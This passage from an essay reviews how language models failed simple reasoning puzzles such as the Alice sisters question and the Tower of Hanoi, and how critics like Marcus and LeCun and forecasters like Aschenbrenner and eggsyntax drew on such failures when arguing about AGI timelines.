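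A single success also doesn't mean every product built on these models will succeed. Pedro tried the Sally riddle on a fast voice version of GPT-4o, which failed only when the user had opened with a greeting. Pedro complained that reasoning models, which might have done better, took too long to answer.

The typical error still appears. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (October 2026), a paper about training methods, reproduces a chain of reasoning about Harry, who has 3 sisters and 5 brothers. The reasoning correctly gives his sister Harriet 2 sisters but gives her only 5 brothers, which leaves out Harry. This single example doesn't show how often leading models make the mistake.

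A high score on the original question is now weak evidence of reasoning. Its wording and answers have been online for two and a half years, and other researchers keep adding to them. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way of organizing a model's reasoning, includes a full worked solution for a family in which Alice has 4 brothers and 3 sisters. Repeated failure on the original question would still be informative, but stronger evidence that a model can reason would have to come from new questions.

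### Easy questions after Alice

Other researchers have written such questions. In July 2025 one team reported that even leading reasoning models failed on simple, program-generated tasks in counting, logic and travel planning. The team could lengthen a task without making any single step harder. As tasks grew longer, the models took statistical shortcuts, made errors in intermediate steps and had trouble with long texts. These failures are less clear-cut than those on the AIW problem, because a long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

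The same team also rewrote well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. The models did very well on the originals but often failed the easier versions, even when they could solve a differently worded problem with the same logic. This is the mistake GPT-4 made on the altered river-crossing puzzle in 2024, and it suggests that resemblance to a familiar puzzle could still mislead reasoning models.

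By 2026 failures on easy questions had become much less frequent, at least among the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions. The highest of these consistency scores was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

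Requiring consistency is close to what Nezhurina and colleagues had asked for. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) had already proposed a similar strict standard, under which a model passes a benchmark only if it scores 100%. Some drop in scores is unavoidable when a test requires several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop would have been far larger in 2024, since GPT-4 would almost never have got all four variations of the AIW problem right.

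The way Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. They started from examples of AI errors that people had shared widely on social media and wrote new prompts of the same types. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure seem absurd for such a capable model. High scores on these prompts are therefore good evidence of progress. The remaining errors are real, but they don't indicate how often a typical user would encounter one.

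Most of these errors no longer involve questions like Alice's. Visual perception tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these tasks than on text.

People still far outperformed models on harder visual tasks in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports that three people averaged 96.1% on 85 items, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results on reasoning and coding tests. Three people are a small sample, but each scored above 94%, so testing more people would be unlikely to narrow the gap much.

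## What critics and forecasters concluded about AGI timelines

Nezhurina and colleagues posted their preprint on 4 June 2024. The same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

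Aschenbrenner arrived at the date by extending the growth trend in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency because both improve a model. He counted this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means giving models tools and other help in using abilities they already have.

Failures on easy questions are an obvious reason to doubt such a forecast. The argument is that a system close to AGI would not fail tasks this simple, that current models do fail them, and that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) has not removed the cause. If so, extending the trend will not lead to AGI, and somebody has to find a new method first. Nobody knows how long that would take, so the argument can't be used to date AGI.

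Marcus, LeCun and other prominent critics based their case about AGI on evidence other than the Alice results, although those results seem ideal for supporting the second premise. Writers who did cite Alice tended to draw other conclusions.

### What writers used the Alice results for

Mind Matters cited the results to argue that chatbots are unfit for real-world problems, but made no claim about when AGI might arrive. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites the preprint as evidence that language models often violate logical consistency. Højer, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. Training makes these probabilities match the data but doesn't force them to follow rules of logic.

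Højer proposes two measures of consistency. Under the first, a change to a prompt that preserves its logic must shift the output probabilities by no more than a small amount, ε. Under the second, the model must give any conclusion that follows from a text a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ close to zero.

The second measure suits the Alice question better because changing the number of sisters also changes the correct answer. GPT-4 almost always failed with 4 sisters and 1 brother, so its δ for that version was close to 1. Its δ was close to 0 with 4 brothers and 1 sister.

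Højer concludes that researchers should call what models do "inference" instead of "reasoning". This conclusion concerns how models work and what to call it, and Højer makes no forecast. A model could do most office work without meeting Højer's definition of reasoning.

### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus doesn't seem to have written about the Alice paper, but he responded to Aschenbrenner within a day. In *AGI by 2027?*, Marcus (2024) disputed what Aschenbrenner's graph implied, that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high-school student. He wrote that GPT-4 could write an average term paper but did very few things reliably. He also complained that Aschenbrenner assumed steady progress in the graph despite unsolved problems with hallucinations, planning and reasoning. He added that no model since GPT-4 had improved on it as much as GPT-4 had improved on the models of 2020.

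Marcus called the graph's scale arbitrary, since it matched amounts of computing power to levels of human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had a similar objection but drew a different conclusion. In an article that Portside reposted, he says AGI by 2027 is plausible because people know too little about how far away human-level research is to rule it out.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, may have been reacting to the Alice paper when he posted that people should not confuse reasoning and common sense with storing and retrieving facts. The post appears in AI News' *Talaria* (2024), a digest covering 7 to 10 June, days after the preprint, but the digest doesn't identify what prompted it. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models that had done poorly on the Alice question, wrote this part of the digest.

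LeCun's general view predates the preprint. In an earlier interview, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces in part, he said that intelligent systems need four abilities, namely understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In a May 2025 interview that *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he said that scaling up language models would never produce human-level AI. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported him as saying that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of the systems people call agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

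LeCun's argument doesn't depend on word puzzles, since a model could answer every version of the Alice question and still lack the understanding of the physical world that he considers necessary. Marcus agrees with LeCun about scaling but resents LeCun's share of the credit. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus complains that LeCun first mocked the criticism and later presented it as his own.

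### The dispute over Apple's puzzle study

Marcus made his case more fully in 2025, after researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight.

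Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never managed eight, and that OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that the models' results didn't improve even when the researchers gave them the algorithm and they only had to follow it.

Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and he called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote". He had argued since 1998 that neural networks can handle problems similar to their training data but tend to break down on others, a problem known as distribution shift. He saw the result as a new example of this weakness.

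The programmer Simon Willison thought Apple's study got far more attention than it deserved. He saw it as a more thorough version of the usual trick questions, with puzzles so long that models ran out of room for the answer. The Apple researchers, however, reported that the models began to reason less as the puzzles got harder, even though they had enough room left.

Ordinary slips can't easily explain the drop either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if each move carried the same small, independent risk of error, the success rate for eight should be about the square of the rate for seven. A model that solved seven discs 80% of the time would then solve eight about 64% of the time, but the observed rate was close to zero. There must have been another cause, which could have been a habit of giving up on long answers or an inability to reason.

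A popular rebuttal listed Claude as a co-author, under the name "C. Opus". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, reported that it contained mathematical errors and that its human author had admitted it was a joke. That discredits the rebuttal but doesn't answer Willison's objection. Two readers who commented on Marcus's earlier article said chatbots had given them correct solutions for eight and nine discs, and that one of the chatbots had also written code. The reader with the nine-disc solution said it had worked only at off-peak times. A short program is also a much easier way to solve the eight-disc puzzle than writing out all 255 moves.

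Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that he had no interest in an AGI that couldn't do arithmetic. A system that fails simple tasks can't be AGI in his sense, which makes the first premise of the sceptical argument easier to defend. But his standard is stricter than Aschenbrenner's, because a system could do an AI researcher's job while making some mistakes, as human researchers do.

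### How reasoning failures changed one forecast

The clearest attempt to connect reasoning failures with Aschenbrenner's predicted date for AGI is *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (24 June 2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax. Neither the essay nor the long discussion below it mentions the "Alice in Wonderland" results.

The essay defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in new situations. It gives three examples of models failing at this: rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving ARC puzzles, which require working out a visual rule from a few examples. When researchers disguised the block problems by replacing familiar words with unrelated ones, even the largest models almost always failed.

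If more scaling or better tools could not fix this limitation in reasoning, eggsyntax argued, AGI was at least one major breakthrough away and Aschenbrenner's trend line was misleading. An AI that couldn't schedule a meeting would also be unlikely to carry out a coup. If the limitation was not fundamental, Aschenbrenner's forecast became much more plausible.

The essay also gives a more optimistic explanation, from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. A model that fails 5% of the time at each step will complete a 15-step task only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Reducing the failure rate to 1% raises this to 86%, so modest improvements could make long tasks suddenly possible. This explanation fits the Alice results less well, because the question needs only a step or two and GPT-4 failed one variation almost every time.

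Commenters found problems with the evidence. One showed that the scheduling test contained errors, including a meeting plan that required a travel time the question didn't give. Another noted that the human score on the block problems, 78%, came from testing 50 people on a single problem, while GPT-4's 35% came from many problems. The disguised versions were so ungrammatical that people would have struggled with them. As with the Alice question, nobody had carefully compared the models with humans.

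Some commenters also doubted that a missing ability would delay AGI. One argued that if language models lack some essential ingredient, a smaller system that has it could become powerful sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. Another thought language models reason very badly but still expected AGI in roughly 1 to 15 years because so much money was going into research. In reply to a similar argument, eggsyntax said the most recent breakthrough that was big enough might have been the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, and that investors might lose patience.

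Four months later, after OpenAI had released o1-preview, eggsyntax published *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), which gave revised probabilities. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, compared with a previous best of 57.6%, and 52.8% of the disguised ones, where earlier models had scored at most 4.3%. It scored 21.2% on a public set of ARC puzzles, up from 9% for GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 21% without being a reasoning model.

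| Prediction | June 2024 | After o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on block and ARC puzzles as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before systems that combine them with other methods | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation reaches 85% on ARC with tools | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current design, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

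The writer eggsyntax concluded that AGI could plausibly come from scaling language models and that people should expect it sooner. Eggsyntax had said in advance which results would matter, and changed the forecast when they came in. One remaining doubt was that o1-preview used much more computing power per question than earlier models, but eggsyntax reasoned that companies would gladly pay for that on valuable work such as research.

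Leaders of AI companies also shortened their AGI timelines around this time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five years away" in January 2025.

### Whether fixing the examples fixes the fault

Marcus had a version of this argument with the blogger Scott Alexander in 2022. Newer GPT models had stopped making most of the errors on Marcus's earlier lists, so Alexander predicted that developers would soon fix the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. In his reply, quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (Alexander, 2022), Marcus agreed that a correct answer had become more likely for any given example, but saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

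Predictions that language models will never do something have a poor record. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller found that GPT-2 couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained only on text could do this. In the June 2024 essay, eggsyntax described how the next model repeatedly disproved such claims, especially Marcus's, soon after they were made.

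Marcus's answer is still reasonable, within limits, because the fine-tuning experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed that training on a problem can remove a failure without removing its cause. But if critics infer the cause from failures, they should also count the disappearance of those failures as some evidence against it. The LessWrong essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* does not accept this.

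If Marcus is right about an underlying fault, models should do worse as problems become less familiar, which makes his claim easier to test. In June 2025 he cited models' failure to solve any of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems designed to limit contamination. He also agreed to a bet at 10 to 1 odds with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. They took the criteria from essays Marcus had already published, which makes it harder for either of them to change the standard afterwards.

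### How the forecasts turned out

When eggsyntax revised the forecast in late 2024, a commenter pointed to a very hard new mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, evidently FrontierMath, on which no model scored above 5 to 10%. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 scored about 25% on it.

Many forecasters had expected slower progress in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, thought an AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave a higher but still low probability. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

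The models' success on the olympiad's problems counts heavily against the view that the failures of 2024 were a sign that progress would soon stall. It is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of Marcus's claim, because the problems are new each year and models could not have solved them just by repeating familiar examples.

The record doesn't show when AGI will arrive. Aschenbrenner's predicted date hasn't arrived, and mathematics scores don't measure whether a system can do most intellectual work. Some sceptics' predictions will take longer to check. One expects that on 1 January 2030 AGI will neither exist nor be imminent, and cites the models' weakness on ARC puzzles and their simple factual mistakes, such as claiming that an event in 2025 caused one in 2024.

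### Why easy failures predict little about hard tasks

The first premise, that a system near AGI would not fail such simple tasks, assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for people and machines. Two results conflict with this assumption. NuminaMath-7B won a contest with olympiad-style problems but scored close to zero on the AIW problem, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. Among the reasoning models that Nezhurina and colleagues compared, s1.1-32B had the best score on AIW Friends but one of the lowest on the AIME competition. These results suggest that failure on an easy task is a weaker warning about hard tasks than it would be if the same models tended to fail at both.

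A forecast also needs a rate of change, which can't be worked out from a model's failure on one date. GPT-4o's average score on the AIW problem fairly measured its unreliability in mid-2024, but nobody could have predicted from it that o1-preview would score close to 1 a few months later. That prediction would have required scores from several generations of models and some idea of what developers were about to try.

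Even a quite unreliable model can make rapid progress on some very hard problems if a computer can check its solutions and someone pays for the failed attempts. Computers can check formal proofs, for example, and programs that come with good tests. If a model solves such a problem only 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

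People who ask a chatbot an everyday question usually see one answer and have no automatic way to check it. A fault like GPT-4's, which produced the same wrong answer nearly every time, could delay the use of AI for work that nobody checks, even while the same models improve quickly at mathematics and programming.
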